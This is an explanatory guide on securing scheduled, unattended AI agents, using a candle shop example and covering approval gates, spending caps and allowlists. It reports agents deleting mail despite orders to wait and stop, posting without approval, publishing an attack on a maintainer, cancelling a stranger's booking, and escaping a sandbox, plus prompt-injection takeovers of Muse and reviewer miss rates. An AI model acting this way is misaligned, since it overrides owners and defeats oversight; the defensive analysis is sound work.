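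Even when a verified owner gives the order, the agent may read untrustworthy content while carrying it out. If the owner logs in and asks for a summary of the inbox, a hostile email can still influence the agent, so during that task it should have only the tools needed to write a summary.

### Changes to login and recovery details

Changes to passwords, recovery addresses and phone numbers need the strictest check because they can lock the owner out. The candle shop's agents should have no tool for making these changes. A company whose agent helps with account recovery, as Meta's did, needs to confirm them through a second channel, meaning a way of reaching the account holder that the company had on file before the request arrived.

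For example, the company might send the customer's registered phone a notice that describes the proposed change and asks for approval. Ordinary code would make the change only after the customer approved it. The agent could tell the customer to expect the notice, but could not choose where it went or approve the change itself. Changes to payment details need the same check, since a new bank account for a supplier redirects every later payment.

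The second channel has to be separate in practice. Doug and Mira asked the disputed account to confirm its own identity, which gave them no new evidence. Approval codes sent to an inbox the agent reads are no better, because an outsider who controls the agent could have it supply the code. A phone app or hardware security key the agent can't operate avoids this problem.

These checks will turn away some honest people. A customer who has lost access to both their phone and their email may have no registered channel left. The company can have a trained employee examine other evidence, then send a warning to every contact on file and wait several days before making the change. If someone else made the request, the real owner may see the warning in time to object. The delay is annoying for an honest customer, but recovering a stolen account may take weeks.

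## Running the agent on a schedule

A scheduled run is one started by a clock or timer rather than a person. For example, the candle shop's posting agent may start at seven in the morning without anyone asking it to, unlike in the earlier examples. The model and its tools may be the same as when someone is using the agent, but nobody is there to notice an odd reply, refuse a permission request or switch the agent off.

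### Heartbeats and cron jobs

The open-source assistant OpenClaw had two kinds of timer when it became popular. One was the heartbeat, which woke the agent at regular intervals to check whether anything needed attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the July 2026 version, in which the software prompted the model every 30 minutes by default to read a checklist file and follow it. The checklist might include checking for urgent email. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a short all-clear, which the software hid from the owner.

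The other timer was the cron job, named after a Unix program that starts other programs at set times. An owner might use one to get an inbox summary at seven every morning. By default, a heartbeat ran in the agent's main session, with the earlier conversation in its context. A cron job could run in a separate session and send its result to a chosen channel, as Shapira and colleagues explain.

Two of the heartbeat's defaults were risky for an agent with write access. The heartbeat ran at all hours, 48 times a day, unless the owner set limits. It also did not send its closing message unless the owner chose a destination. The agent could still use its tools during a run, so it could email a customer without the owner being notified.

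In *v2026.8.1*, OpenClaw merged the two timers into a single scheduling system called Automations and stopped reading the checklist file. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, a migration command turns old heartbeats into ordinary jobs that the owner can edit. Older versions still have the original heartbeat, and a job that runs every half hour in the new system creates most of the same risks.

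Some jobs now start when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, so an outsider who can send that email can decide when the agent runs. OpenClaw's new watcher for ordinary mailboxes has suitably strict limits. It is off by default, accepts only authenticated mail from listed senders, and starts a reader that can't send or change mail.

Schedules can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the shop's owner wants to pay a supplier on the 15th of the month, but only if it falls on a Monday. In the notation OpenClaw uses, the obvious way to write this means every 15th and every Monday. The job would run five or six times a month instead of once at most. Checking the job's next few run dates before switching it on would reveal the mistake.

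### What an unattended run may do

Anthropic offers three ways to schedule work in Claude Code, its coding agent. A cloud task runs even when the owner's computer is off, and other software can also start it. A local task runs on the owner's computer and can use the files and tools there. The third option, for quick checks, repeats a request while a session is open.

A local task normally works on whatever is in its folder when it runs, including unfinished changes. If the candle shop's owner stopped halfway through editing the price list on Friday, Saturday's run could publish the wrong prices. Anthropic lets the owner give each run its own copy of the project instead, so that the run and the owner don't edit the same files.

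Muse asks before sensitive steps, but OpenClaw leaves more of this to the owner. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, if a logged-in person creates a job without choosing any tools, the job gets an unrestricted tool policy. If an agent creates the job, the job can use only the tools the agent had then, and the agent can't add more to the job later.

When an OpenClaw run needs permission to execute a command, the software sends the owner a request and the run waits. If the owner chooses "Always allow", later runs of that job can go ahead without a new request. Owners who are busy when the request arrives have an obvious reason to choose that option.

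When OpenClaw runs a job in a separate session, it tells the model that nobody is present to clarify or approve, and that it should return a finished result, not a question. This keeps jobs from stalling, but it makes vague instructions more dangerous. An agent told to "sort out unhappy customers" might ask the owner what that means during a live conversation, but in a separate-session run it has to interpret the phrase itself or report that it couldn't do the job.

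### What carries over between runs

A scheduled run needs a credential that works when the owner is absent, often one renewed with a refresh token, so the job can keep running after it is no longer needed. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* warns that deleting a conversation doesn't remove the jobs linked to it. For example, a weekly report that an employee set up in a chat keeps running after the employee deletes the chat. However, OpenClaw stops the next run if an administrator deletes the employee's user profile, and the job can't use a new owner's access until that person accepts it.

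Approvals can outlast their purpose too. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 508 simulated attack cases. Attackers reached their goal in up to 35.1 percentage points more cases when the agent kept approvals from earlier tasks than when it had none. The increase varied greatly between models, and there was none for Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of fresh approvals, because it assumes that every renewed request stops the attack, but a hurried owner might approve the request.

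Text that the agent saves in one run can guide what it does in the next. Suppose a customer falsely tells the candle shop's agent that the owner refunds all late orders, and the agent saves this as "refund late orders". On its next run, the agent reads a note that looks like shop policy and doesn't show that it came from a customer.

Security researchers have shown that instructions injected through a web page can alter an agent's recurring checklist. One successful injection then affects every later run until someone finds the change. Moving the checklist out of an ordinary file helps, but OpenClaw's current jobs can still keep notes, which their own runs can rewrite.

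Some agents also fetch their instructions from a website. Moltbook, the social network for agents, told each new member's agent to return every few hours, download a file of instructions and follow it. An owner's review of the file gave little protection, because the file could change before the agent next downloaded it. Moltbook's operator, or anyone who gained control of the file, could have given new instructions to a large number of agents at once.

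### Retries and duplicate actions

Schedulers repeat failed jobs, which is helpful when a job only reads something. Repeating a job that posts or pays is more dangerous, because the action may already have happened. Google Cloud's *Retry jobs* explains that its scheduler treats a job as failed if no acknowledgement arrives. If the job finished and only the acknowledgement was lost, a retry could post or pay a second time.

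For example, the candle shop's agent sends a $28 refund at 02:00. The payment service returns the money, but the shop's connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The scheduler starts the job again. The new run finds the same complaint and no record of a refund, so it reasonably sends another $28.

If a restart interrupts a scheduled agent job before it delivers its result, OpenClaw may retry the job once and ask the agent to check what the earlier run did. But OpenClaw's *How automations work* warns that the effects of interrupted tools are "not guaranteed exactly once". OpenClaw doesn't automatically replay interrupted commands and scripts, and it doesn't resend a message when it can't tell whether the first one arrived.

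By default, OpenClaw catches up on missed jobs after the computer has been off. This is useful for a weekly backup, but a late post could mislead customers by advertising a sale that has ended. The owner can set OpenClaw to skip missed recurring jobs, which is normally the better choice for posting.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, and later posted an apology. It wasn't clear at first whether a person had written the attack or ordered it.

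The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, with scheduled reminders to look for replies, find projects and propose changes. The operator claimed to have given it little guidance beyond short messages and to have often let it decide how to respond. The operator also said that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that nobody read the post before it went out.

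The operator also published the agent's personality file, which encouraged strong opinions and included an instruction not to back down. The operator could not say which lines the agent had changed itself, and so did not know exactly what instructions it had been following.

Shambaugh thought the agent had probably acted on its own, but much of this depends on the word of its anonymous operator, who has a reason to minimise their part. Outsiders can't tell whether the operator hinted at a reply, or whether a timer or a message started the run that wrote the post. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often agents attack people unprompted. It is more useful as evidence about supervision because, by the operator's own account, the agent could publish under its own name at any hour without anyone reading the text first.

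Willison quotes a smaller case from August 2026. An OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 found that a gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this by successfully cancelling the spot of the first person on a waiting list, then reported that its user had moved from fourth to third. The quotation doesn't show whether the user was watching. With a person present, the agent could have reported the suspected flaw and waited, and the stranger would have kept their place.

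The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied were passive, which is some evidence in the other direction. However, the agents' heartbeats and cron jobs were faulty and often failed to run, at least until an update on 10 February. The study also lasted only two weeks, so it can't show what an agent would do over several months with reliable timers.

### A weekend without supervision

Suppose an agent that runs every half hour goes wrong at 18:00 on Friday, and nobody looks at it until 09:00 on Monday. It runs 126 times in those 63 hours, counting the one at 18:00. The table assumes that the agent pays one wrong $50 refund per run, which is the shop's limit for a single refund.

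| When the agent can run | Runs before 09:00 on Monday | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| At all hours | 126 | $6,300 |
| From 08:00 to 22:00 every day | 66 | $3,300 |
| At all hours, but the owner stops it at noon on Saturday | 36 | $1,800 |
| From 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays | 0 | $0 |

Checking the agent once on Saturday saves more than switching it off every night, provided the owner looks at what the agent did and not only whether it ran. The candle shop's agents could not as easily lose this much, because each refund needs a real order, but an agent that sends emails or public replies has no such restriction.

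Automatic failure alerts won't necessarily help. OpenClaw can alert the owner after two execution failures in a row and switches off a recurring job after ten. But a refund to the wrong person counts as a successful execution, so the job's history would show 126 successes.

A scheduled check can also fail without the owner noticing. A job that checks for complaints may lose its access on Friday evening. If the software treats a failed check as "no complaints", the owner will see no sign of a problem all weekend. OpenClaw advises people who write such checks to report failures as well as results, since a check that reports nothing when it breaks appears to be working.

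### Keeping the schedule out of the agent's control

The owner should set the times, instructions and tools for each job, and software should stop the agent from changing them. The agent can still have a little freedom. In OpenClaw, it can propose when a recurring job should next check, within the owner's minimum and maximum. OpenClaw can also give a run permission to delete its own job, but no others. A hijacked agent could use that permission to stop useful work, but not to create more runs for itself.

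These controls work only if the agent can't bypass the scheduler. OpenClaw warns that a program that a job starts directly on the host computer may be able to change the scheduler's configuration files. An agent that can run any command on that computer may be able to do the same. The agent should run on a separate machine or under a restricted user account, with the schedule stored where the agent can't change it.

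If the instructions come from a website, the owner can save the version they checked and have the agent use that copy. When the site publishes a new version, the owner reads it before replacing the saved copy. The agent will miss some updates this way, but an agent with access to a real inbox shouldn't automatically accept new instructions from a website.

Some scheduled jobs don't need a model when they run. The candle shop's posting agent can write the next day's three posts in the afternoon, while the owner is there to read them. Ordinary software then publishes them on time. Nothing anyone writes overnight can change the posts, and the agent doesn't need a publishing credential.

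### A fresh session for each run

Starting each run in a fresh session stops a bad instruction in one conversation from carrying into the next. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* describes agent software that does this for all cron jobs, so the owner has to include everything the agent needs in the job's instructions. OpenClaw also offers fresh sessions, but the owner has to choose them, because a job created in a chat normally reads part of that conversation each time it runs.

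A fresh session doesn't help if the run loads a note that a hijacked run wrote. The safest note is a fixed-format record written by ordinary software, such as the number of the last message handled. If the agent needs to save free text, the owner can review it before later runs use it. Some research systems instead label stored text with its origin, so that software can restrict what a run may do after reading it.

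The drawback is that the agent remembers less, so a customer who explained a problem on Thursday may have to explain it again on Friday. For order questions, the software can restore most of what matters by looking up the order and its refunds, but it can't restore a sympathetic conversation without also bringing back the customer's words.

### Permissions that expire

Permission for a scheduled job should have an end date, so that a forgotten job stops by itself. The shop might give its agent access to holiday orders until 10 January, after which the owner has to renew it. An owner with many jobs should spread out the renewal dates, or they may renew everything at once without checking each one.

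Approvals for single actions can be much narrower. According to course slides from UT Austin, an approval should cover the exact effect the person reviewed, expire, and work only once. For a post, the software would store the approved text, picture, account and publication time. If the agent changed a word afterwards, the approval would no longer apply.

Zhang and colleagues' results support tying approvals to a task. When a saved approval covered only the exact same resource, such as a particular file or recipient, instead of any use of the same tool, the highest attack success rate for any model fell from 35.1% to 3.9%. When approvals applied only to the current task, no attack succeeded. But the owner then has to give permission again for each new task, which removes most of the convenience of saving approvals. That is reasonable for refunds but not worth the trouble for reading the public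 catalogue.

### Preventing duplicate payments and posts

The shop's software can prevent a second refund by giving each refund a fixed identifier, usually called an idempotency key, before it contacts the payment service. Many payment services accept these keys. If the service receives the same request twice with the same key, it returns the first result instead of paying again.

The key has to stay the same when the job retries, so the model shouldn't generate it. For the 02:00 refund, the software could build the key from the complaint's message number and the order number, so a new run that finds the same complaint would produce the same key. Since services may delete old keys after a while, the shop should keep its own record and refuse a second refund for the same complaint.

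Social networks may not offer anything similar. The software can instead record that it is about to publish the seven o'clock post, then check the shop's page before trying again. It should look for a post from that account in that time slot, not just identical text, because a model may word the second version differently. If the software still can't tell whether the post went out, it is better to leave it for the owner. A missing post does the shop less harm than a duplicated payment, but a page that repeated a post every half hour would soon lose followers.

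### Doing less out of hours

An agent doesn't need the same permissions all week. Its software can use a read-only credential at night, so that the service itself rejects any attempt to write. The candle shop could divide the work like this:

| Job | Weekdays, 09:00 to 18:00 | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Publish posts | Ordinary software publishes posts the owner has approved | The same |
| Answer product questions | An agent answers from the public catalogue | The same |
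| Answer order questions | The writer looks up the order and replies | The writer prepares a draft |
| Pay refunds | The writer pays within the shop's limits | The request waits |
| Change a schedule | The owner signs in and changes it | The same |

At 60 private messages a day, about 158 would arrive between Friday evening and Monday morning. If half concern orders or refunds, the owner comes back to 79 drafts and requests, which take about 40 minutes to check at half a minute each. A customer who writes just after closing time on Friday may wait more than 60 hours for an answer. Ordinary software can at least immediately send a fixed acknowledgement that says when to expect a reply.

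Some businesses can't accept that delay. A hotel, for example, may need to change bookings on a Saturday night. It could allow only that action at all hours, have someone check the changes during the weekend, and leave refunds and public posts until Monday.

Before switching on any of these jobs, the owner should watch one complete run. When OpenClaw turns a repeated request into a schedule, it runs the job immediately and removes it if the test fails. The test takes real actions, so a posting job should first publish to a private test account. The owner can see where the agent asks for permission and what it does when a tool fails, which are harder to find out when the job runs overnight.

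## Asking a person before the agent acts

The candle shop's weekend refunds are supposed to wait until Monday, when the owner can review them. An approval gate is a point at which software holds an action until a person or a policy allows it. With a gate, the harness holds each refund whether or not the model asks the owner first. Writing "ask me before paying" in the agent's instructions can't guarantee this, because the model may lose the instruction, misread it or follow a later message instead.

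### The deletions in Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. The agent started deleting mail anyway, according to posts by Yue that Willison quotes. She had used the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

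Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits in the model's context window. Her instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The test inbox had been too small to trigger it.

Yue then tried to stop the agent from her phone. A screenshot shows that she told it to stop three times in about two minutes while it kept running commands. She had to run to the computer. Like her order to wait, her orders to stop relied on the model to obey. A dependable stop button works from the owner's phone and either shuts down the harness or makes it refuse further tool calls.

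Goldman reports that Yue lost her entire inbox. The commands in the screenshot targeted older mail that wasn't on a list of messages to keep, so the loss may have been smaller. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but many careful owners would have written the same instruction. She didn't need an approval gate for this job, because an agent with a read-only token could have listed its suggestions without being able to delete anything.

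### The reply on Meta's internal forum

The following month, an agent at Meta posted an answer on an internal forum without its user's approval. The user, an engineer, had asked it to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted there. Only the engineer was meant to see the answer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

The answer was wrong, and another employee followed it. For almost two hours, staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also reports that Meta had no evidence anyone had exploited the access.

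Meta's spokesperson pointed out that the agent had only answered a question, that the forum labelled the answer as automated, and that a person could have given the same bad advice. These points are fair, but they understate the effect a post can have when readers act on it. Requiring approval before the agent posted would have given the engineer a chance to read the answer first. This might not have prevented the incident, because the engineer could have approved the bad advice. The Verge says it is unclear whether the engineer had meant to publish the answer.

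An owner can avoid this kind of accident by giving the agent one tool that shows a draft and no tool that publishes it.

### How Muse's gate works

Meta built an approval gate into Muse. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that the designers assumed the agent might be under attack and tried to limit the damage it could do.

Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that other users' agents can't reach. The machine has two compartments. One, the "runtime cell", holds the agent's harness, its working files and the programs it runs, and is where untrusted content arrives. Even full administrator rights inside the cell give only an ordinary user's rights outside it. The protective services run outside the cell and include models that scan the main model's input and output for prompt injection, the credential store, and a process called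 Sentinel.

Suppose a user asks Muse to email a restaurant about a booking:

1. The model writes the email inside the cell and calls the tool that sends it.
2. The call goes to Sentinel, since Meta's design gives the agent no other way to reach the internet.
3. Sentinel looks for a permission that covers the action. SiliconANGLE describes this as matching whatever leaves the machine to an existing policy.
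4. Sentinel allows the email, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios.
5. If the email needs approval, as it does by default, Sentinel asks the user. The request doesn't pass through the agent's model, so a hijacked model can't reword it or skip it.
6. Once the user agrees, Sentinel attaches the credential and the email goes out.

A user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta also plans a version of the virtual machine that the company itself can't read. This would improve privacy but not change what the agent can do.

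### Flaws found in Muse

According to Forkast, Meta employees reported problems before the launch, including ways around the guardrails, exposed photos and errors that the software silently ignored. Those reports concern an unfinished product. Sheasha also admits that letting early versions run unattended "didn't always work out as planned".

Two other flaws affected the virtual machine's isolation. One could have let a Muse user escape the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases at Meta, which fixed the flaw just before launch, according to Koebler's *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026). The other could have let an attacker into a user's machine. An outside researcher reported it to Meta, which then strengthened its safety warning to users, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability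 Found* (2026).

The most serious public finding came on 20 November 2026, when the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could take over a user's agent and, by combining several flaws, the cloud machine it ran on. *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the user's conversations and stored memories went to an outside server without any approval request. The researchers could also alter both, and eventually reached the store that holds the logins for connected accounts.

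NebuSec tested this in a laboratory and said that no real users were affected. It also said that Meta had fixed all the flaws before publication. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) repeats this claim, but Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes by 22 November.

Cornelißen still considers the basic idea of Muse's design sound, and that seems right, because without the separate compartments an attacker would have needed fewer flaws to reach the logins. But Muse's gate runs on the same machine as the agent, so someone who takes over the whole machine can bypass it. A gate that runs elsewhere is harder to bypass. For example, Google's servers won't send email for an agent that has only a read-only token.

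The approval step must also verify that the person answering is the owner. Otherwise, someone who stole an agent's token through a flaw like the one in Muse's Mac app might be able to approve requests as well as make them.

Meta pays up to $300,000 for reports of flaws in Muse, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Rewards of that size show that Meta takes such attacks seriously, but they do not show how many flaws remain. A product with millions of users and a large bounty also attracts more researchers, so the published flaws do not show that Muse is less safe than its rivals.

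### How carefully people approve

Even an approval step that nobody can bypass depends on how well the person answering it judges each request. The best published figures come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

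Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But their other behaviour suggests that they were tired of being asked. By June, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the requests or told the software to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

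Those testers were working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner does. A refund is also easier to judge than a line of code. The decline over a session probably matters more to an owner than the 13.6%, because people who aren't programmers get bored too.

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Anthropic then confined the agent to a restricted area of the computer, with no network access by default, where it could do most work without asking. This cut approval requests by 84%.

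Asking people to approve a whole plan, rather than each action, may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but only 3% of individual requests. People may disagree with plans more often, but they evidently read many of them. An approved plan can still go wrong while the agent carries it out. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only about 36% of the time. A payment near the end of a long job therefore needs its own approval.

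### Letting software approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a second model. Actions that only read, and edits inside the current project, go ahead without a check. The second model reviews the rest in two stages. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower review with more reasoning.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to allow a bad action. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, because injected instructions usually arrive through them. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user how to proceed, or ends the run if nobody is there.

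| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Missed 11% |
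| Paid testers, August 2026 | The same 1,053 commands | Missed 86.4% |

The quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second stage removed most of those false alarms but let more overreaching actions through. The 17% miss rate is rough because it represents only about nine actions, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

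The strongest evidence for automated approval is its direct comparison with human testers. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943, which is hardly worth 1,053 interruptions. Auto mode also did as well late in a session as at the start.

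Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

The first argument against relying on the reviewer is that, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion. Similarly, the candle shop's owner might tell an agent to "keep customers happy", and a reviewer could take that as permission for a $200 refund.

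A reviewer that looks for the user's consent is also little help when someone has deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a ready-made task that included stealing login details. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that only fixed limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped it. Asking the employee for approval might not have helped either, since the employee had already chosen to run the task.

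The acceptable miss rate depends on how much harm each miss can do. If an agent attempted one bad action a week, a 17% miss rate would let about nine through each year. A shop could survive nine undeserved $28 refunds, but not nine changes to the bank account that receives its income. Anthropic, which sells the product it was testing, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

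A shop should use automated approval for frequent, cheap actions that would otherwise go ahead unchecked, and have a person approve rare, expensive ones. The person will probably also check requests more carefully if there are only a few.

### What a request should show

A good approval request contains everything the owner needs to decide without opening another window. One that reads only "Agent wants to issue a refund. Allow?" gives the owner no details to check. In this example, a customer of the candle shop has asked for a $64 refund, which is more than the agent may issue without approval.

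| What the request shows | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Action and amount | Refund $64 of a $64 order | The customer complained about only one of two candles |
| Account | The shop's payment account | The agent is about to use the owner's personal account |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the order, and the customer's full name | The money is going to someone else |
| Exact text | The whole message that will accompany the refund | The agent has promised a free replacement as well |
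| What prompted it | The customer's own message and photograph | The photograph shows another shop's candle |
| History | One earlier refund, in October | The customer makes a habit of such claims |

Ordinary software should fill in these details from the shop's records and the proposed action. If the model writes the request, a hijacked model can describe a payment to a stranger as a routine refund. The software can show the agent's reasons below the facts, clearly labelled, or leave them out, as Anthropic does for its automated reviewer. The software can pass the customer's message straight to the owner, so the candle shop's writer still never sees it.

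Approval requests need to identify recipients especially clearly. The fake invoices of October 2026 would probably have got through if the request had shown only "Forward to Accounts". Showing the full forwarding address, with a note that nobody at the company had ever written to it, would have had a much better chance of stopping the fraud.

The owner also has to understand the question. Anthropic decided that office workers using its Cowork agent shouldn't have to judge technical commands, so Cowork relies on fixed boundaries. A candle seller can judge a refund or an apology, but probably not a command that deletes files. If the software can't describe an action in words the owner understands, it should block the action instead of asking.

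### Carrying out what the owner approved

After the owner approves a refund or a post, the software should use a stored copy to carry out the exact action the owner saw. It shouldn't ask the model to produce the action again, because the model might change a word or an amount the second time, or read a hostile message in between. If the owner edits a draft before approving it, the software should send the edited version.

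The agent also has to ask before it starts any part of the action. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside Anthropic reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the software read a project's settings and acted on them before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making the software wait for the user's answer.

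The owner should answer approval requests on a page or in an app that the agent can't operate. If the agent controls a browser where the owner is logged in to the approval page, it may be able to press the button itself. A "yes" typed into the chat is also risky, because the model has to work out what it refers to. If the owner types "yes, fine" about tomorrow's post, the agent may treat it as approval to send a refund too.

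If the owner doesn't answer, the action shouldn't happen, and the request should expire after a day or two. The facts may have changed while the request was waiting, so the software should check them again before it acts.

### The candle shop's approvals

Breeanna Whitehead, who runs an AI consultancy, told Goldman that the real skill is designing the handoff between agent and person. Some work can go entirely to the agent, some needs a quick review, and some should stay with people. One of Whitehead's clients wanted to automate its messages to investors. The agent drafted them well but couldn't detect when an investor was losing interest, so a person decided whether to send each one.

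For the candle shop, the division might look like this on a weekday. The numbers are invented, but they fit the 60 private messages and 140 comments assumed earlier.

| Action | Times a day | What happens | Requests to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a private product question from the public catalogue | 15 | Runs freely | 0 |
| Look up an order and reply about it | 24 | Runs freely | 0 |
| Refund up to $50 on a customer's first claim | 4 | Runs freely | 0 |
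| Reply to a public comment | 20 | Becomes a draft | 20 |
| Publish a post | 3 | Becomes a draft | 3 |
| Refund more than $50, or pay a second claim | 1 | Always waits | 1 |
| Send a replacement to a new address | 1 | Always waits | 1 |

This produces 25 requests a day. The owner spends about 18 minutes on them, with half a minute for each of the 23 drafts and three minutes for each of the other two. The remaining 15 private messages don't fit the reader's form, so the owner answers them directly, along with any comments that don't fit. The agents can't change passwords or recovery details, so the owner never receives requests for those changes.

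Approving all 68 actions in the table would take the owner 34 minutes at half a minute each, and the two that matter most would be mixed in with 66 routine ones. Anthropic's testers missed nearly everything after 50 requests, fewer than the owner would face, although the owner's requests would be easier to read because they would be in plain English.

Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that it is reasonable to leave an agent to do tasks such as tracking news overnight, but he doubted that this extended to answering customer feedback. The candle shop does let its catalogue agent answer product questions at night, because a bad answer should do limited damage. An owner who sells more dangerous products, such as medicines, should turn those answers into drafts as well.

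Public replies are the easiest place to save time. Many commenters ask the same few questions, so the owner could write standard answers about opening times and delivery costs, and let the agent choose between them without approval. An automated reviewer could check the other drafts for insults, personal details and promises of money. The owner should still read those drafts for the first few weeks, to see what the reviewer misses.

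Monday morning is harder because the 79 order drafts and refund requests from the weekend will be waiting, along with about 50 more drafts if the owner has ignored comments too. The owner won't read all 130 with equal care. The software should put the 16 or so that involve refunds or new addresses at the top, while the owner is still fresh, and show the rest in smaller batches during the day.

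## Limits that software enforces whatever the model decides

An owner who answers 25 approval requests a day will eventually approve a bad one, and an automated reviewer will miss some too. An action limit is a cap, allowlist or rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so it holds whatever the model has read and whether or not anyone is watching. The candle shop's owner can choose limits by assuming that an outsider already controls the agent, then asking how much harm each of its tools could do before anyone noticed.

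### The worst weekend

Suppose the single agent that the shop's owner first had in mind goes wrong at 18:00 on Friday, as in the earlier weekend example. In each of its 126 runs before Monday morning, it pays two wrong refunds of $50:

126 × 2 × $50 = $12,600

Each of those payments is within the shop's $50 limit. If the payment software also blocked any refund that would take the day's total above $250, the agent could pay at most 4 × $250 = $1,000 over the weekend, which spans four calendar dates. The shop pays about four routine refunds on a normal day, each at most $50, so the cap would not block them.

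| Limit | Most the agent can pay that weekend |
|---|---|
| $50 per refund | $12,600 |
| $50 per run | $6,300 |
| $250 per calendar day | $1,000 |
| $250 in any 24 hours | $750 |
| $250 until the owner next signs in | $250 |

A cap that resets at midnight lets the agent use up Friday's allowance by 19:00 and Saturday's by 01:00, so half the $1,000 is gone within seven hours. The last row is the safest for an unattended weekend, though honest customers may have to wait once the $250 runs out.

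The software has to keep the running total of refunds somewhere the agent can't change it. It also has to count each refund toward the cap before paying it. Otherwise, two runs could both check the total when it is $200, both issue a $50 refund, and push the total over the cap to $300. It's better if the payment service can enforce the cap itself, because a thief with a copy of the key can ignore limits in the shop's own software.

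### Recipients, delays, deletion and the network

The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting an email agent send messages only to a list of approved recipients. The list should contain complete addresses, because an entry covering everyone at a large mail provider lets in any attacker with an account there. The agent also must not be able to add to the list. If the software treats the owner's contacts as approved, an agent that can save a contact can approve its own recipients.

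Holding outgoing email for ten minutes gives someone time to cancel it, but at three in the morning probably nobody will be there to do so. A delay works better with a limit on the number of messages sent. The candle shop answers about 60 private messages a day, so its software could send the first 20 replies in an hour immediately and hold any more until the owner has looked at them.

Instead of a delete tool, the owner can give the agent one that moves items to a folder the agent can't empty. Summer Yue's agent could still have cleared her inbox with such a tool, but she could have moved the mail back. An ordinary folder is safer than the service's bin, which may delete its contents automatically after a few weeks.

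A network allowlist restricts which internet addresses the agent's machine can contact. The shop's writer needs to reach only the model provider, the order system, the messaging service and the payment service. An agent that has to browse needs a looser restriction. The Forum describes products that refuse to open a web address automatically unless it is already publicly indexed, which stops an attacker from having the agent send out stolen data by opening a new address that contains it. Some also offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials.

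### What held and what broke at Anthropic

Anthropic has published an account of how it contains Claude, including the failures. The company puts most of its effort into restricting what an agent can reach, because even a well-trained model sometimes fails. On the ART benchmark, about 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but an attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in 5% to 6% of tests. Claude models have also escaped a sandbox (a restricted area of a computer) to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

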